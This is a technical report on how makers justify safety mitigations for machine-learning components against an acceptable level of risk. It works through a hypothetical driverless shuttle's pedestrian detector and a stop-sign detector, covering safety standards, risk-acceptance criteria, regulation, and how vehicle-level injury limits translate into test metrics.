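# Justifying safety mitigations for machine-learning components against an acceptable level of risk

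## What has to be justified, and why machine learning makes it hard

A machine-learning component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Vehicle and machine builders use these components for tasks such as finding people in camera images. The components still make some errors, however carefully developers train them. Where an error can hurt someone, developers add safety measures inside or around the component. They must then justify these measures by showing that the remaining risk is low enough.

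A hypothetical driverless shuttle is designed to carry passengers along a fixed route through a town. A neural network, the pedestrian detector, marks every person it finds in each camera image, and the shuttle brakes for the people marked. The detector misses some pedestrians, so the maker adds a runtime monitor, which checks the detector during operation and slows the shuttle when the output seems unreliable. The maker also adds a radar check, which brakes the shuttle if radar picks up something in its path where the detector has marked nobody, and lowers the speed limit. An assessor, who has to approve the shuttle before it takes passengers, asks whether these measures are enough. The list of measures does not show how many missed detections would still end in a collision.

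### The basic terms

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, here the shuttle continuing towards a person it has not detected. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) sets out the usual process for assessing hazards. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, record each hazard in a log that they keep up to date for the life of the system, estimate likelihood and severity, and then write safety requirements that specify how much each risk must be reduced.

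A mitigation is any measure that makes a component's errors rarer or less harmful, whether the developers apply it in development or the system applies it in operation. Better training data and the radar check are both mitigations. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) takes an order of preference for industrial machinery from the standard ISO 12100. Designers should first remove or limit the hazard through the design itself, then add protective devices, and only then warn the user about what remains. The shuttle's speed limit is a design measure, since it makes any collision less severe, while the monitor and the radar check are protective devices. The paper also explains why makers are tempted to rely on protective devices instead of design measures. A blanket speed limit reduces performance all the time. A device that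 reacts only when a person is near reduces it much less, but its safety depends on many assumptions about the surroundings, which engineers find hard to list and even harder to check.

Residual risk is the risk that remains when all mitigations are in place. In safety-critical engineering, a named risk owner must decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, applies the same practice to those models.

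The standards refer to residual risk and effectiveness, but an assessor also needs a term for how much one mitigation reduces risk in the finished system. A working term is residual benefit, which is the risk reduction that remains after subtracting the mitigation's own failures, the harm it adds, and whatever the other mitigations would have caught anyway. For example, the shuttle's radar check will miss some people, and it will sometimes brake for a drain cover and throw a standing passenger to the floor. For some of the pedestrians it does catch, the monitor would have slowed the shuttle anyway. Adler and Klaes make the point about added harm for protective devices in general, noting that an emergency stop in the wrong situation can itself be dangerous.

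The justification has to be set out in a safety case (or assurance case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains a top-level claim, reasoning that breaks the claim into smaller ones, evidence for those, and the assumptions the argument depends on. These assumptions can restrict how the system is used. For example, if a factory uses an infrared camera to detect workers, the safety case depends on body heat showing through their clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what people wear near the machine.

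### How older standards managed without failure rates

Assessors of conventional software rarely had to ask how much each safety measure helped. Hardware parts corrode and wear out at random, so engineers can estimate their failure rates from tests and industry databases. Software fails when an input triggers a mistake in its specification or design, and statistics can establish little about such failures in advance. According to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can demonstrate failure rates no lower than about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. The most critical aircraft software corresponds to a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flying hour, and they cite an estimate that testing to that level would take 114,155 years.

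The standards committees worked around the problem by grading software by the consequences of its failure and asking for more rigorous development at the higher grades. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has a target. For example, a safety function at SIL 4 may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. But Adler and Klaes point out that engineers apply those targets only to random hardware faults. For software, engineers use the level only to select techniques from a table, which gives no figure for what any technique achieves.

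Road vehicles have a similar scheme in ISO 26262, with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A up to D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives the table of error-handling mechanisms as an example. At ASIL C the only highly recommended mechanism is graceful degradation, in which a system continues to provide reduced service after a failure. At ASIL D the developer also needs independent parallel redundancy. Aviation takes a similar approach. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and bases the rigour of development on the severity of a malfunction. The aviation software standard DO-178B includes an express warning that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

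This arrangement had critics long before neural networks. According to Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced integrity levels as a substitute for probabilities, and IEC 61508 later attached failure-rate bands to the same levels. Bishop found no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to those bands. The number of faults grows with the size of a program, so the same process might leave 3 faults in a thousand lines of code and 3,000 in a million. For a real project of 200,000 lines built to a SIL 1 process, Bishop's worst-case calculation gave one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 implies 100,000 hours or more. The system still met its actual safety requirements, because substantial mitigation outside the software reduced the chance that a dangerous failure would lead to an accident.

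So the tables rested on engineering judgement even for ordinary code. Habli and colleagues quote two other safety engineers, Felix Redmill and John McDermid, who make much the same point; McDermid doubted that the processes for higher levels produce software that fails less often. Engineers judging ordinary code can at least draw on a specification to check the program against and decades of practice with the techniques in the tables, but they have neither for a trained model.

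### What is different about a trained model

Machine learning is needed largely because nobody can write down the correct output for every image a shuttle might encounter. Training examples take the place of the missing specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that even a short requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden the person may be, and how many wrong outputs in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

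The gap makes many conventional verification and testing methods unusable. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed how many of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would remain usable, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods are lost, even if engineers can understand the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, three quarters of the verification methods are lost, though testing is hardly affected. Neural networks usually lack both a specification and an interpretable implementation.

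What developers can do instead is state a condition on the model's behaviour and look for evidence that it holds. Burton writes the condition as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) for the output of the machine-learning system, and G for the guarantee that the output has to satisfy. In the shuttle's case, A might be that the person is within a certain distance and not fully hidden, and G that the detector marks them in enough consecutive images for the shuttle to stop. No one can prove this for all possible images, so Burton settles for a proportion:

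(probability of inputs where A and G both hold) ÷ (probability of inputs where A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the stated limit that the developers use to judge whether the result is acceptable. Each probability is the chance of encountering a particular input within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to work. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for something as varied as traffic.

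That ignorance matters because a model's errors cluster in particular weak spots, which may come from gaps in its training data. If the errors fell evenly over all inputs, any large enough set of test images would give roughly the right error rate. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, takes a traffic-sign detector through a development process. One of the detector's safety requirements is to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the video frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres. Suppose that a detector scores exactly 95% and the vehicle gets ten frames of each sign. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in all ten would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the misses all fell on the same signs, the vehicle would drive past one stop sign in twenty without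 detecting it in any frame.

Real detectors lie somewhere between, and fog is one of the conditions in which misses cluster. Hawkins treats it as especially hard for the camera in question. In tests with artificial haze, the chosen model met its required accuracy score only up to a haze setting of 0.5. An average over all weather conditions would not reveal that limit, and a safety case for the shuttle that gave only the detector's average miss rate would not reveal a similar limit.

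One could extend the old scheme with new tables that list measures for machine learning at each integrity level. Adler and Klaes consider this and see two obstacles. First, the new measures should be as effective for trained models as the old ones are for programmed software, but no standard has ever quantified the effectiveness of the old ones, so there is no figure to match. Second, the targets seem unattainable. Adler and Klaes write that models for common classification tasks misclassify between one input in ten and one in a thousand even after their developers have applied many of the usual measures, whereas SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

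The comparison is rough, because the shuttle captures many images of each pedestrian, and an error on one image is not yet a failure of the safety function. Still, those error rates are 10 to 10,000 times higher than the SIL 4 band, which gives an idea of how much risk reduction mitigations may have to provide. Most of it would have to come from the measures around the model, and it is largely unknown whether they can achieve this. Burton thought that a set of proven methods might emerge over time for particular applications, and wanted researchers who propose a safety method to show that it lowers the overall rate of safety-related failures, not merely that it improves some property of the model.

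### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults, meaning hardware failures and mistakes in design or programming. ISO 21448 covers harm from performance limits, where everything works as built but the function is not good enough for the situation, and from misuse that the maker could have foreseen. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is roughly risk that society would not accept in the circumstances. If the shuttle's camera loses power, ISO 26262 applies. ISO 21448 applies if the detector misses a child in fog because of an insufficiency, which is a weakness in the trained model that causes errors on certain inputs without any fault in hardware or code.

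ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts both to AI in series-production road vehicles, and this report assumes the shuttle is one. According to its introduction, AI applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast that the standard cannot specify in detail what process or product would reduce residual risk to an acceptable level. It sets out principles for an argument that each project has to make for itself.

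The central requirement for mitigations, as Hawkins lists it, is that developers define sufficient measures for the AI components to meet their safety requirements, and sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the errors that remain. They must then argue that the chosen combination is effective. Listing measures, or showing that each is good practice, is not enough, because the argument has to cover the combination, including measures that overlap or interfere with each other. The requirement sets no threshold, however, and doesn't prescribe how to measure effectiveness.

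It also covers only architectural and development measures for the AI system itself. These include the shuttle's monitor and better training data. The speed limit probably falls outside its scope because it acts on the whole vehicle. The detector's developers have to report its known weaknesses to the team responsible for the vehicle's safety, who can then decide on such a measure and justify it in the vehicle's safety case.

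ISO marked the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, and has dropped two earlier proposals for revising it. ISO plans to replace it with a series of full International Standards. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Work on two companion reports began in June 2026. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* comes closest to supplying the missing way to measure effectiveness, and the other report applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Registration is an early stage, so for now an assessor can hold the shuttle's maker only to the 2024 edition.

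The maker follows a fixed order, though it often has to return to earlier steps. It first establishes what level of risk is acceptable, then works out what each mitigation must achieve to reach that level. Next, it measures what the mitigations achieve, allowing for overlap between them and any harm they add, and gathers enough test evidence to support the figures. It then writes the argument, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and checks after release that the mitigations work on the road.

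## Setting the level of risk that counts as acceptable

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". A vehicle can therefore be safe in the standards' sense and still pose some risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) contrasts this with the dictionary meaning, under which a safe person is not at risk at all. No vehicle in open traffic could meet that stricter meaning, because developers cannot foresee every situation and a shuttle cautious enough to rule out every collision would hardly move. Nolte and colleagues warn that a regulation based on the strict meaning would leave developers unsure of their legal position and could keep the vehicles off the road.

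The definition does not specify whose morals count. Passengers who want a quick journey and people who cross the road in front of the shuttle may disagree about how much danger is tolerable. The definition also leaves "context" open. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo approves new versions of its system, takes the context to include the vehicle, the ODD, the places of operation and the size of the fleet. Fleet size matters because 500 shuttles will fail to detect about ten times as many pedestrians as 50 identical ones. Finally, the definition sets no numerical limit. ISO 21448 leaves the developer to set an acceptance criterion, which may be qualitative or quantitative.

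Minimum endogenous mortality, GAMAB and positive risk balance each set a fixed limit on risk, and these limits can differ widely for the same shuttle. ALARP, the duty to keep reducing risk until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, sets no fixed limit, so engineers often combine it with a rule that does. All shuttle figures below are illustrative.

### Minimum endogenous mortality

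The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a rule called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). The rule starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children between about 5 and 15, which the standard puts at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new technical system should add very little to this rate. By convention, the limit is a twentieth of it, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, on the assumption that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems.

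Suppose 5,000 people ride the shuttles or regularly walk along the route. The limit for the fleet is then 5,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.05 deaths a year, or one death in 20 years. If the shuttles together run for 50,000 hours a year, the limit is one death per million hours.

This limit is strict by the standards of road traffic. Germany has about 2,800 road deaths a year among some 84 million people, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per person. If all road traffic counted as one technical system, human driving would exceed the limit more than threefold. A technology that halved the present risk would still exceed it, and people would go on using the more dangerous vehicles.

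The numbers behind the limit are also somewhat arbitrary. Children's death rates in many rich countries are now well below the standard's figure, so an up-to-date calculation would give a tighter limit. Someone has to decide whether "one system" means this shuttle fleet or every driverless vehicle in the town. The conversion into hours is also odd, because the same limit per person allows ten times as many deaths per hour of driving if 50,000 people use the route instead of 5,000.

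### GAMAB

French railway engineers instead use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to pose no more risk overall than a comparable existing one. EN 50126 also describes this rule.

Suppose the shuttle replaces an older driverless model that followed a cable buried in the road. Over 2 million kilometres, the old model seriously injured four people: three passengers who fell and one pedestrian. The new shuttle may therefore cause up to two serious injuries per million kilometres. Only the total counts, so it would still be acceptable if it seriously injured one passenger and three pedestrians over the same distance.

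Four injuries are too few to set a precise limit, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 5 per million kilometres. The rule is more workable for railways, which have long records from similar lines. Developers mostly use machine learning for functions that no earlier technical system could perform, so they often have no comparable system. Where one exists but has a poor safety record, GAMAB allows the new system to have an equally poor one.

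### Positive risk balance

Positive risk balance compares the automated vehicle with human drivers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving wrote in 2017 that authorities should not license automated systems unless the systems are expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". ISO adopted the term in its 2020 report ISO/TR 4804, expecting automated vehicles to crash less on average than human drivers. ISO/TS 5083:2025 has since replaced that report as ISO's guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems.

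*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) turns the idea into a formula:

k × λ(system) < λ(human), separately for each injury level

Here λ is the average frequency of injuries at that level, and k is a safety factor. With k = 2, the system must injure people less than half as often as human drivers do. The table applies this to the shuttle, with all rates per 10 million kilometres on comparable streets.

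| Injury level | Human drivers | Limit for the shuttle (k = 2) | Shuttle's expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Serious or fatal | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fatal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The shuttle injures 70% fewer people than human drivers and kills 25% fewer, but it fails because its expected death rate is above the limit. Without the safety factor, it would pass at every level.

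The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on which human drivers the maker chooses for the comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles on fixed routes such as the shuttle's, defines unreasonable risk as an increased overall level of risk compared with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a more demanding benchmark, which Nolte and colleagues report is a vehicle driven competently and carefully. Ordinary accident records include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If such drivers caused a third of the 20 injuries in the table, leaving them out would lower the human rate to about 13 and the shuttle's limit to just under 7, which the shuttle would barely meet.

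The human figures also have to cover the same kinds of road and collision as the system's figures. A national average would mislead, because it mixes motorways with town streets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, which is fair only if the human figures exclude the same kind of collision.

It is also hard to show before release that a vehicle meets such a limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) separates the risk in a single traffic scene from the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. Positive risk balance concerns the average risk. The paper concludes that if developers calculate the test distance for highly automated vehicles in the same way as for driver assistance, the distance is too long to be feasible.

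### When a better average hides more harm to one group

The average risk to all road users can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose the 20 people injured by human drivers in the table are 17 vehicle occupants and 3 pedestrians, and the 6 injured by the shuttle are 1 occupant and 5 pedestrians. Total injuries are 70% lower with the shuttle, but pedestrian injuries are two thirds higher. The shuttle would still satisfy a literal reading of the EU definition, which refers to the overall risk for "the vehicle occupants and other road users" together.

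The objection to accepting this result is that pedestrians bear the extra risk without having agreed to it, while people in vehicles get most of the benefit. Nolte and colleagues discuss similar criticism from Philip Koopman and William Widen, who argue that safety involves more than net harm. The German ethics commission's guideline that calls for a positive balance also puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations.

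MEM avoids part of the problem because it limits the risk to each person, whatever others gain, provided the maker applies it to the people most exposed. The usual reply for positive risk balance and GAMAB is to add limits for particular groups or hazards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* does this for severity, so that fewer bruises cannot make up for more deaths. The shuttle's maker could apply the same formula to pedestrians alone. The shuttle would then fail even with k = 1, since 5 is more than 3.

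Separate limits have drawbacks. Children and wheelchair users may be at greater risk than other pedestrians, for example if the detector misses them more often, which is a reason to give them their own limits. But each split leaves fewer accidents to count in each group, which makes the limits harder to check, and a limit that nobody can check gives little protection. A group limit can also rule out a vehicle that does much more good than harm. Rejecting the shuttle would prevent injuries to 2 pedestrians but result in injuries to 16 more vehicle occupants per 10 million kilometres.

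We cannot decide by arithmetic whether that would be right. But in practice the maker usually has options besides releasing the shuttle unchanged or abandoning it. A lower speed limit or a better radar check might bring the pedestrian figure down to 3 while keeping most of the gain for occupants. A separate limit for pedestrians seems worth having, if only because it gives the maker a reason to look for such a measure.

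### How Waymo applies the test

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a vehicle is ready, and the company published its own method partly to encourage consensus. Favarò and colleagues set out twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases a new version of its driving system.

Some of these criteria compare the system with people. Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares the system's collision avoidance with that of a behavioural benchmark, for example a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. It also predicts the system's collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human rate adjusted for a fair comparison. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules and how often the vehicle stops where it should not. Several concern the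 engineering work, such as whether engineers have finished the safety analyses and closed the known problems on time.

Waymo has separate criteria for reviewing vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. This puts the reply to the objection about averages into practice, though the review of vulnerable road users is partly qualitative. Waymo looks at both individual events and overall rates, and Favarò and colleagues consider the choice between them a false one.

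The paper does not publish the targets. It argues that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which metrics can be used to add up the remaining risk. Waymo considers a fully quantitative total of its own results unachievable at present, so its managers form a qualitative judgement from all twelve criteria. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past.

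The owner of each method recommends targets and reports the results, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a safety board approves both the targets and the release. The board may attach conditions to its approval, such as leaving dense fog out of the ODD, introducing the new version gradually, or capping the number of miles the fleet may drive. A cap on miles limits the total harm the fleet can do while the company is still learning, but it does not reduce the risk per mile.

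The shuttle's maker could copy much of this, especially the practice of setting targets before each evaluation begins. But an outside assessor would need more than the paper offers. It doesn't give the targets, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how strict the twelve criteria are. Waymo also has separate teams to write and check its safety case, but both teams work for Waymo.

### What regulators require

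The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to declare its own acceptance criteria. The application form for type approval, the official clearance to sell a vehicle model, has entries for these criteria and for a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated parking, but did not change the definition of unreasonable risk.

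New UN rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and also to operate without unreasonable risk, according to Gardner's *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (2026). A vehicle that is safer than such a driver could therefore still fail the second test. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the careful-driver standard, since some may model a reference driver and others may assess behaviour.

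The UN rules come in two versions (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can turn into national law. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the template on 24 June 2026. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. An assessor therefore cannot apply it to the shuttle before the end of January 2027.

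US law also uses the words "unreasonable risk", but mostly to decide whether a defect calls for a recall. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes the recall decision later. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. It sets no numerical limit on risk and makes no comparison with human drivers. In 1977 a federal appeals court considered General Motors carburettors that could start engine fires. It held that a defect this dangerous is a safety defect if at least some fires are certain to occur.

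Under that approach, a maker must correct a defect even if the vehicle has a good average record. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses, even though its published crash rates were lower than those of human drivers. The shuttle's maker could also face a recall over a detector that misses children in fog. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA invited views on the UN template, partly to inform possible domestic rules, but in May 2026 the United States still had no federal safety rule for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech.

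Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until they can judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, which the Act leaves them to choose. The article does not apply directly to the shuttle, because the Act leaves road vehicles, aircraft and trains to their own approval laws. The EU must bring those laws into line with the Act's requirements over time.

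The EU AI Act as passed in 2024 would have applied Article 9 to AI in products such as medical devices and industrial machines from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law now in force, postpones this, and the Commission's proposal for that law gave 2 August 2028 as the latest date. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) explains that this regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning. It also finds that there are still no concrete, systematic assessment methods that these bodies accept, so a robot maker may know which body has to approve its person detector but not how to satisfy that body.

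### Medical devices and the benefit to patients

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, lets a manufacturer weigh clinical benefit against a remaining risk. The manufacturer first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and reduces each risk as far as those criteria require. If a risk still exceeds the criteria and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence that the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. If the evidence does not show this, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or narrows its intended use. The manufacturer must then also weigh the device's overall residual risk against its benefits.

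Suppose a hospital uses a model that moves brain scans with signs of bleeding to the front of the queue. For every 10,000 patients, the model gets 100 treated sooner but wrongly sends 5 with bleeding to the back. The manufacturer's criterion allows only 2 such delays, and nobody can find another practicable way to reduce them. Under ISO 14971, the model may still be acceptable if clinical evidence shows that faster treatment for the 100 outweighs the harm to the 5. Only benefits to health, patient care and public health count under the standard, so any money the hospital saves is irrelevant.

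The road-vehicle standards have no comparable step. Positive risk balance weighs good effects against bad ones, but it counts only injuries prevented and injuries caused. The shuttle's maker cannot use shorter journeys to justify a pedestrian risk that exceeds its criterion. Nolte and colleagues would give mobility more weight. They point out that people accept some risks when they see enough benefit, and they treat mobility and physical well-being as values that must be balanced.

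The difference makes sense where the person at risk is also the one who benefits. A patient can accept the danger of an operation for the chance of a cure, whereas a pedestrian gains little from somebody else's shuttle ride. The brain-scan model is a less clear case, because the 5 patients who wait longer are not among the 100 who are treated sooner. It can be defended on the grounds that every patient has the same chance of gaining or losing before the scan, but only if the model doesn't miss bleeding more often in one group of patients. If it does, the manufacturer faces the same objection as the shuttle's maker.

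## Working out how much each mitigation must achieve

The developers of a pedestrian detector need to know how many people it may miss, and the engineers who build the monitor and the radar check need to know how many of those misses they must catch. Neither group can work directly from the vehicle's limit on injuries per kilometre. ISO 21448 recommends breaking that limit down into performance that engineers can verify in each component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how engineers from BMW and its partners did this for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. They found ISO 21448 vague about the method. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the limit has already been broken down.

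### From injuries to missed detections

The BMW framework writes the injury rate as a product and solves it for the factor that the system controls. For dangerous situations that arise suddenly, the product is:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability that the system fails to react × probability of a collision × probability of injury

Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. In a simplified example, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the road. An automated car meets such a vehicle about once every 50 hours and always hits it if the system does nothing. One in ten of these collisions is fatal. If the maker allows one death per billion hours from this situation, the probability that the system fails to react must be at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in 2 million such situations.

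That is a demanding target for a single sensor, so the proposed design has three channels, using camera, radar and lidar, and brakes when any two of them request it. If the channels fail independently, which is a strong assumption, each can be allowed to miss the stopped vehicle about once in 2,450 situations.

An annex to ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) explains. Its factors are how often the hazardous behaviour occurs, whether it occurs where it can do harm, whether anyone can still prevent the harm, and how severe the harm is.

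For the shuttle, suppose the maker limits pedestrian injuries to the rate for human drivers in the previous section, 3 per 10 million kilometres. If the shuttle has to brake for a pedestrian about once every 33 kilometres, it has about 300,000 such encounters over that distance, so the limit is 10 injuries per million encounters. The detector alone misses 1,000 pedestrians per million encounters, meaning that it does not mark them in time for the shuttle to stop. The maker counts each miss as an injury. The share of misses that the mitigations must together stop is then:

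1 − (10 ÷ 1,000) = 99%

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on two simplifications. Counting every miss as an injury makes the requirement stricter, since some pedestrians would jump clear. A late detection may also still slow the shuttle before it hits anyone, which is why the BMW engineers avoid a pass/fail limit on detection distance. If only half the misses injured somebody, stopping 98% would be enough. Allotting the whole limit to missed detections makes the requirement looser. If the maker kept half of the limit for brake failures and other causes, the mitigations would have to stop 99.5%.

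### What a test can measure

Burton's acceptance condition from the first section sets a minimum, AC, for how often the guarantees G hold when the assumptions A do. Checking it directly would require knowing how often each input occurs in the ODD. Burton therefore uses a measured failure rate, λ, as a stand-in:

λ = (tested inputs where A holds but G fails) ÷ (tested inputs where A holds)

The system passes if 1 − λ ≥ AC. If one input is one encounter with a pedestrian, the shuttle as a whole must meet an AC of 0.99999, but the detector alone achieves only 0.999.

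The measured rate counts every tested input equally, so it is accurate only if the test contains easy and hard inputs in the same proportions as the road. Suppose the detector misses 500 pedestrians per million encounters in clear weather and 5,500 per million in fog, and a tenth of encounters happen in fog. That gives the 1,000 misses per million used above, with 450 in clear weather and 550 in fog. If only 1% of the test encounters were in fog, the measured rate would be 550 per million. The maker would conclude that stopping 98.2% of misses is enough, and about 18 people per million encounters would be injured instead of 10.

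Burton also wants test inputs that are good at exposing failures, which conflicts with matching how often each condition occurs on the road. Hawkins's verification data for the stop-sign detector contains extra images of extreme weather and lighting. A maker can meet both requirements by measuring the miss rate separately for each condition, then weighting the results by how common each condition is on the route.

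### Three translations for a stop sign

In the BSI traffic-sign case, Hawkins traces a limit down to the trained model. Each step produces something the next team can use but loses some information.

| Level | Requirement | What the step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | |
| One sign | A maximum probability of missing any single sign | Routes with more signs than assumed |
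| Video frames | Correct detection in 95% of frames with a sign within 80 metres | Which frames the detector misses |
| Trained model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | Whether the errors are misses, false detections or misplaced signs |

The first step depends on how many signs the vehicle passes. If the limit were one missed sign per 1,000 miles, a vehicle that passes 100 signs in that distance could miss 1% of them, but one that passes 1,000 could miss only 0.1%. Hawkins does not give the limit or show how 95% was calculated from it, so an assessor could not check from the document whether 95% is strict enough.

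The second step accounts for the frame rate, the number of detections the vehicle needs before it acts, its top speed and its worst braking performance. But a percentage of frames gives every frame equal weight. At a steady speed, a detector that recognises every sign 4 metres late misses 5% of the frames in an 80-metre approach, which does almost no harm. It gets the same score as the detector in the first section, which misses one sign in twenty completely.

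The third step loses the most information because it replaces three requirements with a single score, mean average precision. Besides the 95% requirement, Hawkins requires the detector to report no stop sign in at least 99% of frames without one, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. False detections matter because a vehicle that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

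The score combines precision, the share of reported signs that are real, with recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports. The detector attaches a confidence value to each report, and engineers set the threshold this value must reach before the vehicle acts. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and *EPSM* (2025) defines mean average precision as the mean of average precision over all object types. A report counts as correct only if the box drawn around the sign overlaps the true box enough.

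A detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement. Suppose it never reports a false sign but finds at most 90% of the real ones at any threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and zero beyond that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It meets the average-precision target but misses twice as many frames as the safety requirement allows.

Precision is also an unreliable way to check the limit on false detections, because it depends on the proportion of test images that contain a sign. Consider a detector that finds the sign in 95% of the frames that have one and reports a false sign in 1% of the others. If half the test frames contain a sign, its precision is 99%. If one frame in 100 contains a sign, as might happen on the road, its precision is 49%. The detector behaves identically in both cases and only just meets both safety requirements.

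The limit on position error is in metres, but the score measures how much two boxes overlap in an image. A box can fit a sign perfectly while the vehicle's estimate of the sign's distance is wrong by several metres. Hawkins acknowledges the mismatch and proposes to show that an overlap poor enough to fail the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. That would show only that the score is no stricter than necessary. The safety case needs to show the reverse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out also fails the score. Overlap is also a poor guide to danger because, as *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out, it treats many kinds of misplacement alike.

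Hawkins warns that developers who use a composite score must understand how the three measures combine in it, and describes the chosen limit as an acceptable trade-off between them. But the original requirements don't allow a trade-off, so a detector that rarely reports false signs isn't allowed to miss more real ones in return.

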